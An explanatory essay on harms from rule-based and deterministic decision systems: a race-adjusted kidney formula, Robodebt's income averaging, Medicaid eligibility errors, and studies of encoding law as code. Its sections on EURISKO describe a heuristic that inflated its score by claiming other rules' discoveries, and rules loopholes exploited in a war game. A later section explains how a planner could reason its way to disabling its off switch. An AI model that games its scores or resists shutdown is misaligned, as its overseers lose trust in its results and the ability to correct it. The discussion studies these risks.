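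The last number is the race coefficient. Earlier studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured filtration rate. The researchers who designed the formula therefore chose to include race, but they learned the value of its coefficient by fitting the formula to data on 8,254 people. Laboratories then applied the formula as a fixed rule.

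For a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 3.7, the formula gives a filtration rate of 20.7. For a white man with the same age and blood test, it gives 17.9. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that American patients can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once their rate falls to about 20, so only the white man qualifies. At this age, a white man reaches the threshold at a creatinine level of about 3.4, and a Black man at about 3.8.

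In September 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race, as announced in the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021). It also recommended wider use of a second blood test, for a protein called cystatin C. Researchers had compared several formulas with direct measurements in 4,050 people:

| Formula | Estimate for the Black man of 50 | Median error, Black patients | Median error, other patients |
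|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20.7 | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, race coefficient left out | 17.9 | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 | 19.1 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, with cystatin C | Needs the second test | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

Deleting the race coefficient would have increased the typical error for Black patients. The new creatinine formula spreads the error over everyone, but the gap between Black patients and others is 7.6 points, up from 3.2 under the old formula. An estimate that is too high can delay a transplant, while one that is too low can lead doctors to wrongly diagnose kidney disease or withhold a useful drug. The formula with cystatin C also omits race, but its gap was slightly smaller than the old formula's. In this case, adding a second measurement improved both accuracy and fairness more than removing a term from the formula did.

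The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees organ transplants in the United States, has required race-neutral formulas since July 2022, but this change did not restore waiting time that patients had already lost. Since January 2023, OPTN has also required hospitals to find the Black candidates whom the old formula delayed and backdate their waiting time, as described in *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. Good Morning America reported that one patient learned her wait should have started in 2015 instead of April 2019.

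By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026). When the policy took effect, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. Transplants among other candidates did not change significantly, so a general rise in transplants is an unlikely explanation, although the study was not a randomised trial.

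Anyone can recalculate an old kidney function estimate exactly, but only if the blood test result still exists. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covers 274 eligible patients at one hospital. Of these, 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records, and only 109 regained transplant waiting time.

### Readable rules that no person wrote

A training procedure can also produce whole rules, commonly as a decision tree or a rule list. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a decision. For example, the procedure might first pick the question that best separates past approvals from past refusals, then repeat the search within each branch. In a rule list, the first rule that matches the case decides it. Inductive logic programming takes examples and background knowledge, both written in logical form, and searches for rules that imply all the positive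 examples and none of the negative ones.

After training, programs of all three kinds can be as deterministic as MYCIN, and people can read them if they are short enough, but they can still carry learned bias. If St George's had trained such a program on its selectors' gradings, the training might well have produced a rule about surnames without anyone intending it.

In *Symbolic AI for XAI* (2020), Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues tested whether rules learned in this way would expose a known bias. They used 24,000 invented CVs, each with a score calculated from the candidate's merits. In one version of the data, they added 0.2 points to every man's score. They then used a form of inductive logic programming to learn rules that reproduced the scores. One rule gives the top score to a female candidate with the highest level of education and a medium amount of experience.

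The rule shows that gender affects the score, which nobody could read from the numbers in a neural network. But on its own it seems to favour women, although the data favoured men. The researchers had to count how often each gender appeared across the rules to find the direction of the bias. Leaving gender out of the data may not help, because other facts about a candidate can stand in for it. Ortega and colleagues cite earlier work in which a recruitment model reproduced such biases without any demographic information as input.

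A survey found that inductive logic programming has safety advantages over neural networks. People can read the learned rules, edit them by adding or removing clauses, and often check them against a formal requirement. They can also impose requirements before learning starts, though systems designed to tolerate errors in the data may not follow these requirements strictly. In a study with 16 participants, access to the learned rules helped people apply a concept that they could not work out for themselves.

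The survey finds that renaming terms or duplicating examples doesn't change what an inductive logic programming system learns, but reversing a single example can change the rules completely, so one wrong record may matter a great deal. The method also needs neat symbolic data and performs far worse than neural networks on almost all tasks. Combining it with neural networks tends to lose the safety advantages. Inductive logic programming may therefore suit a benefits office with well-structured records, but it can't replace the models that read letters or scans.

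### Whether written bias is easier to find

Bias in written rules can persist even when, as supporters of such rules argue, people could find it by reading them. At St George's, one look at the program's weights would have revealed the bias. Yet Collier recalls that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised concerns in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who knew did not report it.

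Collier found the bias by changing the facts of one case and comparing the scores, as an auditor might, without reading any rules. The system's determinism helped him more than the readability of its rules did, and the same test works on a neural network.

Anyone who looked up the kidney formula could see its race coefficient, yet it stayed in use for over a decade because many doctors thought it was right. David Jones, a historian of medicine at Harvard, says in The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) that people saw such adjustments as progressive but did not check carefully enough how the tools worked in practice. As of March 2025, 42 risk calculators still used race or ethnicity in some way. More specialties and institutions have since moved away from such tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Readability did help, because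 critics could name the exact number they objected to and researchers could test formulas without it.

Reading the rules is least useful for finding bias when the rules look neutral. None of DUO's three criteria mentions migration, and their unequal effect went unnoticed for over ten years. Journalists exposed it by talking to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students. DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that 97 per cent of the lawyers' 376 cases involved students from ethnic minorities. This figure can't measure the disparity, because students who hire lawyers are not a random sample, but it was striking enough to prompt an investigation.

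Holstege and colleagues tried to detect the disparity without data on students' origins, using a program that sorts people into clusters and looks for the one with the most unusual results. It picked out students who were more often in vocational education, living near their parents, and aged 15–18 or 25–50. These traits largely repeat DUO's criteria. Only the statistics office's figures on origin showed that the cluster matched students with a non-European background.

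To find unequal effects, an organisation therefore needs to know which groups people belong to, and it often lacks this information. After the St George's case, the Commission for Racial Equality recommended that the university application form ask about racial origin, because nobody could monitor admissions without that information. In Europe, privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity. The EU's AI Act may allow an exception where such data are strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, but Holstege and colleagues note that how the two laws fit together is still uncertain.

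## Wrong objectives carried out correctly

A rule set can treat every group alike and still hurt people because someone gave it the wrong objective, as in the hospital program that always prescribes the cheapest antibiotic.

An objective can be implicit or explicit. The people who wrote the five gentamicin rules had the patient's recovery in mind, but none of the rules mentions it. The program contains only the resulting policy, which sets out what to do in each condition. A planner, by contrast, holds an explicit goal and a description of the available actions, and it searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal.

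*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how early AI researchers planned the movements of a robot that had to fetch a book. They wrote in logical notation that the book was on the table, the table was at place X and the robot was at place Y. They added general facts, for example that an object moved to a place is then at that place. The goal was the statement that the robot is at the book. The program tried to prove the goal from the other statements, and the proof contained a plan for moving the robot, although nobody had written a rule telling it to go to X.

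Rule sets and planners can both be deterministic and written entirely by people. But a rule set takes a harmful action only if someone wrote that action into a rule, while a planner can find a harmful action that nobody had considered.

A hypothetical benefits agency has 1,000 overdue claims and 100 hours of staff time. Officials set a planner to leave as few claims overdue as possible. For each claim, it can schedule a full decision, which takes 60 minutes, or a request for another document, which takes 5. The agency doesn't count a claim as overdue while waiting for the claimant to respond. Full decisions would leave 900 claims overdue, whereas requests would leave none and take about 83 hours, so the planner schedules 1,000 requests. This plan meets the specification, but it makes 1,000 people who need money look for documents that the agency doesn't need.

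A manager could do the same harm with the rule "if a claim is 30 days old, request another document", but a colleague who read that rule would probably object. The planner's goal sounds harmless, and a reader would notice the problem only by considering the goal together with the definition of "overdue" and the cost of each action.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had an implicit objective and a simple policy. The Department of Human Services proposed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. It was meant to recover money the department supposed it had overpaid to benefit recipients since the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme compared the incomes people had reported with data from the tax office and sent debt notices to those it identified (The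 New Daily, 2023).

Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax data typically covered a whole year. The scheme used income averaging, which treated a person's earnings as if they were spread evenly across every fortnight in the period.

In a hypothetical case, someone earns A$18,200 (Australian dollars) in 13 fortnights of work, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. The benefit rules, simplified here, ignore the first A$150 of earnings a fortnight and reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar above that.

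| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,400 | A$0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$700 | A$700 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | Not on benefit | A$0 |
| Reduction based on the average | Not on benefit | A$275 |

The program concludes that the agency has overpaid this person by

13 × 0.5 × (700 − 150) = A$3,575.

The person reported every dollar correctly and owes nothing.

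Averaging can also miss real overpayments. If someone earns A$300 a fortnight during 13 fortnights on benefit, reports none of it and earns nothing for the rest of the year, the average is A$150 a fortnight. The program finds no debt, although the agency has overpaid A$975. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many benefit recipients don't work standard full-time hours. Averaging is especially likely to give wrong results for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

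A tester who checked the program against the policy would have found no error in the A$3,575 figure, because it is exactly what the policy prescribes. The program could not have flagged the debt as an error either, because the aim of recovering only genuine overpayments was in people's minds, and perhaps in their documents, but not in the calculation.

The government kept using averaging despite repeated warnings, so it would be too generous to call this a specification error, in which the government wrote down a bad method for the sound aim of recovering real overpayments. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging, and several oversight agencies held inquiries. The scheme still continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent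 reform*. The Royal Commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, as The New Daily reports. By then averaging was a policy the government had chosen to keep, so translating it into code more faithfully would not have helped.

*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2023), a government statement, accuses earlier ministers of dismissing concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers for almost five years. The statement comes from those ministers' political opponents, who had promised the inquiry in an election campaign. But the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also found it remarkable how little interest there had been in the scheme's legality. In the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she calls averaging without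 other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. By then, the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. Debt collectors pursued some of them, and mothers told the royal commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

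Holmes began work in August 2022. Her commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received more than 958,000 documents from the government. In her 990-page report, published in July 2023, she called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal", as SBS News reported. She recommended higher benefit payments instead of a special compensation scheme, which she thought would be too complex to set up.

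The government agreed in 2020 to settle the victims' lawsuit for A$1.2 billion, but their lawyers later reopened the A$112 million compensation part because it had not taken account of what the Royal Commission uncovered. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than all the debts the scheme raised.

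The dispute continued in August 2026, when the company that had financed the class action went to an appeals court about its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September Parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026). *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News) reports that the bill exempts the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, and that the government expected to pay the money before the end of the year. Without the exemption, compensation for a false debt could have counted as income and reduced someone's benefit. The law does not change how agencies automate decisions.

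### EURISKO and the rule that took credit

A program that searches among many possibilities usually compares them by a score. The score stands in for what the program's makers want, but the search favours whatever raises the score, even if it does nothing to achieve what they want.

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, ran into this problem with EURISKO, a program he built to discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that each heuristic was an entry in the program's store, with conditions, actions and a number called Worth. Worth ranged from 0 to 1,000 and was supposed to reflect how useful the entry had been. Other things being equal, the program gave priority to heuristics with a higher Worth.

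One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth score of 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it and at first could not work out why it was so good. They then found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its score came from discoveries made by other rules.

EURISKO generated variations on its rules and kept those with high scores, but the scores depended on a record that any rule could edit. Johnson wrote that the heuristic had, in effect, learned how to cheat, though the program contained no concept of cheating. The flaw was hard to repair because the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

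In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes a similar flaw in an imaginary chess robot that keeps a count of the games it has won. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can increase the number without playing. He recommends stating the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. This is easier for chess, where the rules define a win, than for EURISKO, whose purpose was to find ideas that people would consider useful.

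EURISKO only partly fits the definition of a deterministic rule-based system. People wrote its original heuristics as explicit conditions and actions, and Lenat could read H59 well enough to see what was wrong. But the program also wrote and changed its own rules, making some changes at random. In one project, Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of running, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. A program with fixed, hand-written rules could not have produced H59 by itself. EURISKO is therefore better evidence about searching for a high score than about fixed rules. It does show that a program can exploit its score without a neural network or outside training data.

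EURISKO also exploited rules that other people had written. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a war game in which each player has a trillion credits to spend on spaceships. The program proposed fleets, simulated battles between them and looked for what the winners had in common. Under the tournament rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the largest power of ten below its current size, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so after the first hit a ship still had 100 people and could fight as well as before.

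EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, while most rivals had about 20 large ones. It also included a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could stay in the fight while the others withdrew for repairs. The fleet won the 1981 tournament. The organisers then changed the rules and banned repairs, but EURISKO found other loopholes and won again in 1982. Lenat later told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the tournament if he entered and won again.

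Lenat wanted to win, so the loopholes suited him. He describes them as quirks of the rules, not insights into naval warfare. If a navy had used the same rules to model real combat, the search would have produced a fleet that performed well only in the model. Lenat also contributed to the result, and gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first victory.

### The argument about highly capable agents

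Robodebt's program could not plan, and EURISKO's loopholes hurt nobody outside a game. Some researchers argue that a much more capable agent could be dangerous even if people had written all of it by hand. The argument has four premises:

1. The harm an agent can do depends on what it pursues and how capably it pursues it.
2. Neither a goal nor capability requires learning.
3. People cannot write down everything they value.
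4. Being able to read a goal does not make its consequences readable.

If all four are true, a highly capable agent could do great harm while pursuing its goal exactly as written, and people who had read the goal might not foresee the harm.

#### Goals, capability and learning

A capable agent can still have a bad goal. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. Better planning helps an agent reach its goal but gives it no reason to adopt a different one.

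Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argues further that very different goals lead to some of the same harmful behaviour. His chess robot would resist being switched off, because a robot that is off wins no games. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the robot wins six games a day on average and has 100 days left to play, but there is an even chance that its owner will switch it off after 10 days. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect

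0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 60 = 330 wins.

If the planner spends the first day disabling the switch, it can expect 99 × 6 = 594 wins. A planner that maximises expected wins will therefore disable the switch. It can do this without fearing death, as long as its model of the world includes the switch and an action that can disable it. Similar reasoning favours acquiring money, energy and computers, which are useful for almost any goal. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary chess programs because their model contains only the board and the legal moves.

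The calculation doesn't involve learning. Omohundro says he doesn't care whether a system consists of neural networks, theorem provers or production systems (another name for rule-based systems). However, he expects powerful systems to arrive at their common design "through the process of learning and self-improvement". His argument is therefore better support for the claim that a hand-written goal can be dangerous than for the claim that hand-written rules can make an agent capable. Learning is not logically necessary, because a person could in principle type out any program that training could produce, but whether anyone could ever do so in practice is a separate question.

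#### Writing down what people value

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it, then define the words in that definition, and continue until everything is expressed in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of the computer's memory.

Rules of conduct have the same problem. In a 1942 story, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined three laws for robots. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first. Bostrom asks whether the first law requires a robot to minimise the probability of harm to anyone. If so, the other laws never take effect, because the robot could always do something to change this probability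 very slightly. The law also doesn't specify how to weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many, or whether preventing a sadist from tormenting someone counts as harming the sadist.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a commentary on the book from Philosophical Disquisitions, gives the extreme example of a robot that puts everyone into an artificial coma because people in comas are less likely to get hurt. A rule writer could forbid comas, but the search would then move on to the next plan that satisfies the law, which the writer would also have to anticipate. The Traveller organisers ran into this problem when they banned repairs.

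These difficulties matter most for an agent with a wide choice of actions. Developers of a dosing program don't need to define happiness, because the program can only print a dose. *Superintelligence* discusses a comparable idea for advanced AI called "domesticity", which the reading guide *Superintelligence 14* summarises as giving the AI goals that limit what it tries to interfere with. Those limits would also have to be written down correctly, but that may be a smaller task than writing down everything people care about.

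#### Reading a goal and reading its consequences

The goal and rules of chess fit on a few pages, but nobody can predict from them which move a strong program will make in a complicated position. Anyone who could would play as well as the program. Similarly, a planner that searches further than its makers can will sometimes produce plans they did not expect, however clearly they wrote its goal.

Size also makes written systems harder to understand. Luke Muehlhauser discusses this in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He sets out the common view that logic-based systems are usually more transparent than statistical ones, though often less capable, but leaves open whether they remain more transparent as they grow. A logic-based system with 200 rules may be easier to understand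 than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but it is less clear which is easier when each has 100,000.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He gives the example of a small diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. Wentworth argues that the diagram seems easy to understand mostly because of its labels. If someone replaced "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings of letters, the program would calculate the same results. Interpreting a model means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world, and a label doesn't establish that. In Robodebt, for example, a programmer could have stored the average in a variable named "fortnightly income". Anyone reading the code would understand the name,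 but for the worker in the table, the variable would hold A$700 in a fortnight when he earned nothing.

Commenters on Wentworth's post thought he had overstated a good point. One observed that a model with five unlabelled quantities is easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but that the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly matters. The commenter suggested the milder claim that logic-based systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too". Another replied that when people build a system by hand, they choose what each part means and design the part to fit, which nobody does for the parts of a trained network. These objections are convincing for small rule sets that people have checked against the world, but much less reassuring for a hand-written system large enough to run a company or do scientific research.

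### Replies to the argument

People can inspect a written goal before they run the program. For example, an official who read "leave as few claims overdue as possible" could ask what counts as overdue. Muehlhauser quotes the researcher Blay Whitby, who wrote in 1996 that the safety problems of older, hand-written AI "are as nothing compared to" those of neural networks, because people can test a network but typically cannot find out exactly how it works. Some critics also think a good goal is easier to write down than Bostrom suggests. Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputes his view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement.

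Being able to inspect the rules is an advantage, but readers find only the consequences they think of. The designers of the Traveller tournament wrote its rules and built a detailed mathematical model of the game, which convinced them that the best fleet would have about 20 huge ships. EURISKO's fleet of 96 small ships easily beat fleets of that kind.

Another advantage of a written goal is that training cannot replace it with a different one. Developers of a learned system reward the behaviour they want, but the system may learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward, such as the approval of the person rating it. A hand-written planner searches using the goal in its code. This removes one way a good intention can go wrong, but it doesn't help if the written goal is bad. The goal is also less secure if the program can rewrite itself, as EURISKO could. Omohundro expects capable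 agents to protect their goals from change, because a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. If so, they would protect bad goals as well as good ones.

No hand-written system has come near the capability the argument requires, which is the best reason not to worry about this danger at present. Johnson explains that early logic-based planners failed on anything complicated because doubling the number of starting statements squared the number of combinations they had to search. Lenat's program AM explored mathematics with fixed heuristics, and the share of its new concepts that were worth having fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10. Lenat designed his later program, EURISKO, so that it could improve its own control code, but reports that its attempts always resulted in bugs.

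The most capable AI systems today are trained, and few people expect hand-written rules to match them. Combining the two methods may not avoid the problem. In the forum discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, one participant replied that nobody knows how to combine neural networks with symbolic programs to make a system meaningfully safer than neural networks alone. The participant also thought it was a big mistake that so few safety researchers were looking for a way to do this.

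The argument about capable agents is therefore mainly a reason not to assume that a future system would be safe just because people wrote its goal. In today's rule-based systems, the authority people give them matters much more than their intelligence. Robodebt's method needed little more than division and multiplication, and it caused harm because a government treated the result as proof of a debt.

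## Errors in writing the rules

Robodebt's program accurately implemented a bad policy. A sound policy can also cause harm if policy staff misstate it in the specification (a specification error) or programmers write code that doesn't match the specification (an authoring error).

### One policy and five mistakes

Suppose a health insurance law has three provisions:

1. An adult qualifies for full cover if their income is no more than $1,500 a month.
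2. If the adult has a disability, only half of their earnings count as income.
3. An adult who doesn't qualify for full cover can have limited cover, which pays only for family planning, if their income is no more than $2,500 a month.

The law doesn't define disability, so the policy staff have to. Under their specification, an applicant has a disability if the agency's medical records confirm one. The specification also fixes the order of work: look up the disability, calculate the income, test for full cover, and test for limited cover only if the applicant fails the first test. A programmer then writes five rules, which the engine tries from top to bottom:

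1. If the medical record confirms a disability, then income is half of earnings plus any other income.
2. If the medical record does not confirm a disability, then income is all earnings plus any other income.
3. If income is $1,500 or less, then grant full cover and stop.
4. If income is $2,500 or less, then grant limited cover and stop.
5. If no earlier rule has granted cover, then refuse.

A disabled woman earns $2,400 a month and has no other income. Only $1,200 counts, so she should get full cover. Here is what she gets if someone makes a single mistake along the way:

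| Mistake | Example | Kind of error | Her result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing exception | The specification leaves out the provision about half of earnings | Specification | Limited cover |
| Wrong boundary | The specification has "no more than $1,500", but the code has "less than $1,500" | Authoring | Full cover |
| Wrong order of checks | The code tests for limited cover before full cover | Authoring | Limited cover |
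| Undefined term | The specification repeats "has a disability" without a definition, and the programmer takes it to mean "receives a disability pension" | Specification | Limited cover |
| Wrong data field | The code reads a box on the application form marked "unable to work" instead of the medical record | Authoring | Limited cover |

The woman gets the same letter after four of the five mistakes, so an investigator can't tell from the letter what went wrong, but can narrow it down by trying other cases. Someone without a disability who earns $1,000 gets limited cover only if the checks are in the wrong order. Ticking the box on the form changes the woman's result only if the code reads the wrong field. But someone has to compare the specification with the law to find the missing exception.

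The wrong boundary affects only people with an income of exactly $1,500, so it doesn't affect her. That could still be many people. If the state pension is $1,500 a month, everyone who lives on it alone loses full cover.

The kind of error depends on where the mistake first appears. If the specification had included the provision about earnings and the programmer had overlooked it, the missing exception would be an authoring error, and a tester could find it by comparing the code with the specification. The undefined term is harder to classify. The programmer made the harmful choice, but only because the specification left it open.

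People can also add conditions that aren't in the law. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik et al., 2024) cites a Colorado benefits system that asked food aid applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that appears in none of the relevant laws or guidance.

### Michigan's Medicaid system

A dispute in Michigan closely resembles the invented case. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* describes the case of Marie Noon, who has a rare inflammatory disease and takes eight medications a day. She was unable to work for eight years but later returned. In August 2025, after losing her private insurance, she applied for Medicaid, the American public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes or disabilities. Michigan has a route into Medicaid called Freedom to Work for disabled adults with jobs, and for some disabled people the scheme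 is supposed to count only half of their earnings.

The state turned Noon down in September. In its notice, the state gave incorrect information about her income and said she was not disabled. Her lawyer, Anastassia Kolosova, thinks that the state's eligibility system, Bridges, failed to identify Noon as disabled, even though the state already had the information it needed. The state therefore used the wrong income formula and concluded that she earned too much. Noon says that when she phoned for help, state workers knew nothing about Freedom to Work. She paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines and saw her doctor less often until the state approved her in January 2026.

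An earlier problem with Bridges seems to have come from running checks in the wrong order. In September 2024, a lobbyist for mental health providers told the state health department that it was automatically enrolling disabled people in Plan First, a limited plan that covers services such as birth control and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. Many of them had long had full Medicaid because of their disability. Since January 2025, Bridges has blocked approval of Plan First until it has evaluated every other option. Texas made a similar error in 2023, when it put a young woman with Down syndrome, who was recovering from major surgery, into a limited women's health plan.

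Michigan and its contractor both deny that the system has a general fault. Lynn Sutfin, a spokesperson for the health department, said the department was "not aware of any widespread or systemic issues" with the disability routes, and that the change to Plan First was "not to correct system errors". The consulting firm Deloitte, which has run the system since 2006 under contracts worth about $768 million, said it had found no anomalies that routinely caused disabled people to be refused.

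These denials may be partly right. Kolosova's organisation gets perhaps two or three calls a month about Freedom to Work refusals, too few to establish an error rate. She is also inferring the cause from documents, not from the code, and a caseworker could have entered Noon's details wrongly. Enrolment in the Medicaid category that includes disabled people fell by 10 per cent over about four years, but the state attributes this partly to post-pandemic renewals and to people moving to other categories. The denial about Plan First is less convincing. The state acknowledged the change only after KFF Health News produced the lobbyist's email, and the change would have been unnecessary if Bridges had already been evaluating the other options first.

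Deloitte adds that the states own these systems and that it builds them to each state's specifications. If Michigan's specification put Plan First too early, the mistake was the state's, and the contractor would see no anomaly in code that followed it. If the specification had the right order, the mistake was the contractor's. The public evidence doesn't show who made the mistake. State auditors complained in 2010 that the contractor had not passed on the knowledge Michigan needed to maintain Bridges independently, but Sutfin says the state can now do so.

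New federal rules make such mistakes more harmful. A 2025 tax and spending law restricts Medicaid and SNAP, the main American food aid program, but exempts disabled people from many of the restrictions. A system that fails to record a disability may now apply these restrictions to someone who is exempt, as well as use the wrong income formula. States are also rewriting their systems in a hurry. The SNAP restrictions began in 2025, and most major Medicaid changes were due to start after the November 2026 elections. At least 25 states pay Deloitte to build or run their benefit systems, including Tennessee, which in 2024 lost a lawsuit over its treatment of Medicaid recipients.

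### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy law

Escher and colleagues tested how often people encode a law wrongly, which stories like Noon's can't show because they start from a failure. They recruited 19 programmers, who were students or recent graduates with some experience in industry, and six law students who had never studied computer science at university. Five programmers worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. Each solo programmer or pair had up to five hours to turn a passage of American bankruptcy law into a web tool that asks users about their debts and predicts whether the passage applies to them.

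Bankruptcy cancels many kinds of debt. The passage lists three kinds that bankruptcy normally leaves in place: debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, support owed to a child or former spouse, and student debts. Courts can still cancel a student debt if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". They consider each debt separately, so someone who owes child support may still get relief from a student loan.

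Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice about all three kinds of debt. Programmers without legal help built nine of the tools, and teams of a programmer and a law student built the other six. Each group produced one of the two correct tools. Some faulty tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned that a court might cancel a student loan. More than one team thought that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this didn't seem right, but the pair trusted their reading of the text.

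One of the mixed teams made both kinds of error. The law student drew a flowchart, which served as the specification. It ended as soon as a user reported a fraud debt, without asking about the other two kinds of debt. The programmer then removed some of the flowchart's messages and connections and added others. When a test went wrong, the programmer tried slightly different inputs, saw no error and declared that the tool worked. The law student agreed to submit it. Because the program was deterministic, the original inputs would have kept producing the same error.

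The teams handled "undue hardship" in very different ways:

| What the team did | Programmers only | With a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Left users to decide what the phrase meant | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Left out the exception | 1 | 0 |
| Made the courts' tests stricter and more exact | 0 | 5 |
| Sent users to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

The law students knew that the phrase was ambiguous, but most replaced it with something easier to program. For example, many courts ask whether a debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. Several students replaced this test with the federal poverty line, even though courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. People in this experiment consistently chose exact rules that were harsher than the vague ones, although exact rules do not have to be harsher.

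The participants did not recognise the errors in their own tools. Fifteen of the 19 programmers were willing to let court clerks record the tool's output as the official outcome of a case. None of the law students would allow this, though four of the six would have put the tool on a public advice website.

The teams were small and inexperienced, and the researchers did not require them to follow professional software standards. Their results therefore apply more to volunteer projects than to tax software that a company has refined for decades. Six mixed teams are also too few to tell whether legal help reduces errors. But the mixed team that succeeded did work differently from the others. Its law student kept returning to the meaning of the law, learned how the code worked, and finally wrote the instructions in a form close to code.

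### Three encodings of Australian copyright law

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) studied how far legally trained people agree when they encode the same provisions. The participants were three research assistants who had already worked together on such a project. In the first week, without contacting each other, they each spent up to seven and a half hours encoding four sections of Australia's Copyright Act that permit copying for purposes such as research and news reporting. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately encoded three other sections.

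The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of terms or rules two people shared by the average number they had written. If one person used 60 terms, another used 40, and they shared 10, the score was 10 divided by 50, or 20 per cent. The researchers measured again after tidying up the files, for instance by putting names in a standard format and repairing rules that would not run.

| Average agreement | First week | Second week |
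|---|---|---|
| Terms | 4% | 58% |
| Rules | 0% | 1% |
| Terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

Agreeing on a vocabulary probably helped, but people still wrote different rules. The comparison between weeks is imperfect because the sections were different. The scores also measure wording, not legal correctness. For example, "If A or B, then C" means the same as two separate rules for A and B, but the difference counts as a disagreement.

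Some of the differences between the participants' encodings were substantive. The Act requires people to consider five matters when deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two participants encoded these as obligations, but the third did not. One participant also combined research and study into a single term, although an Australian court has considered them separately.

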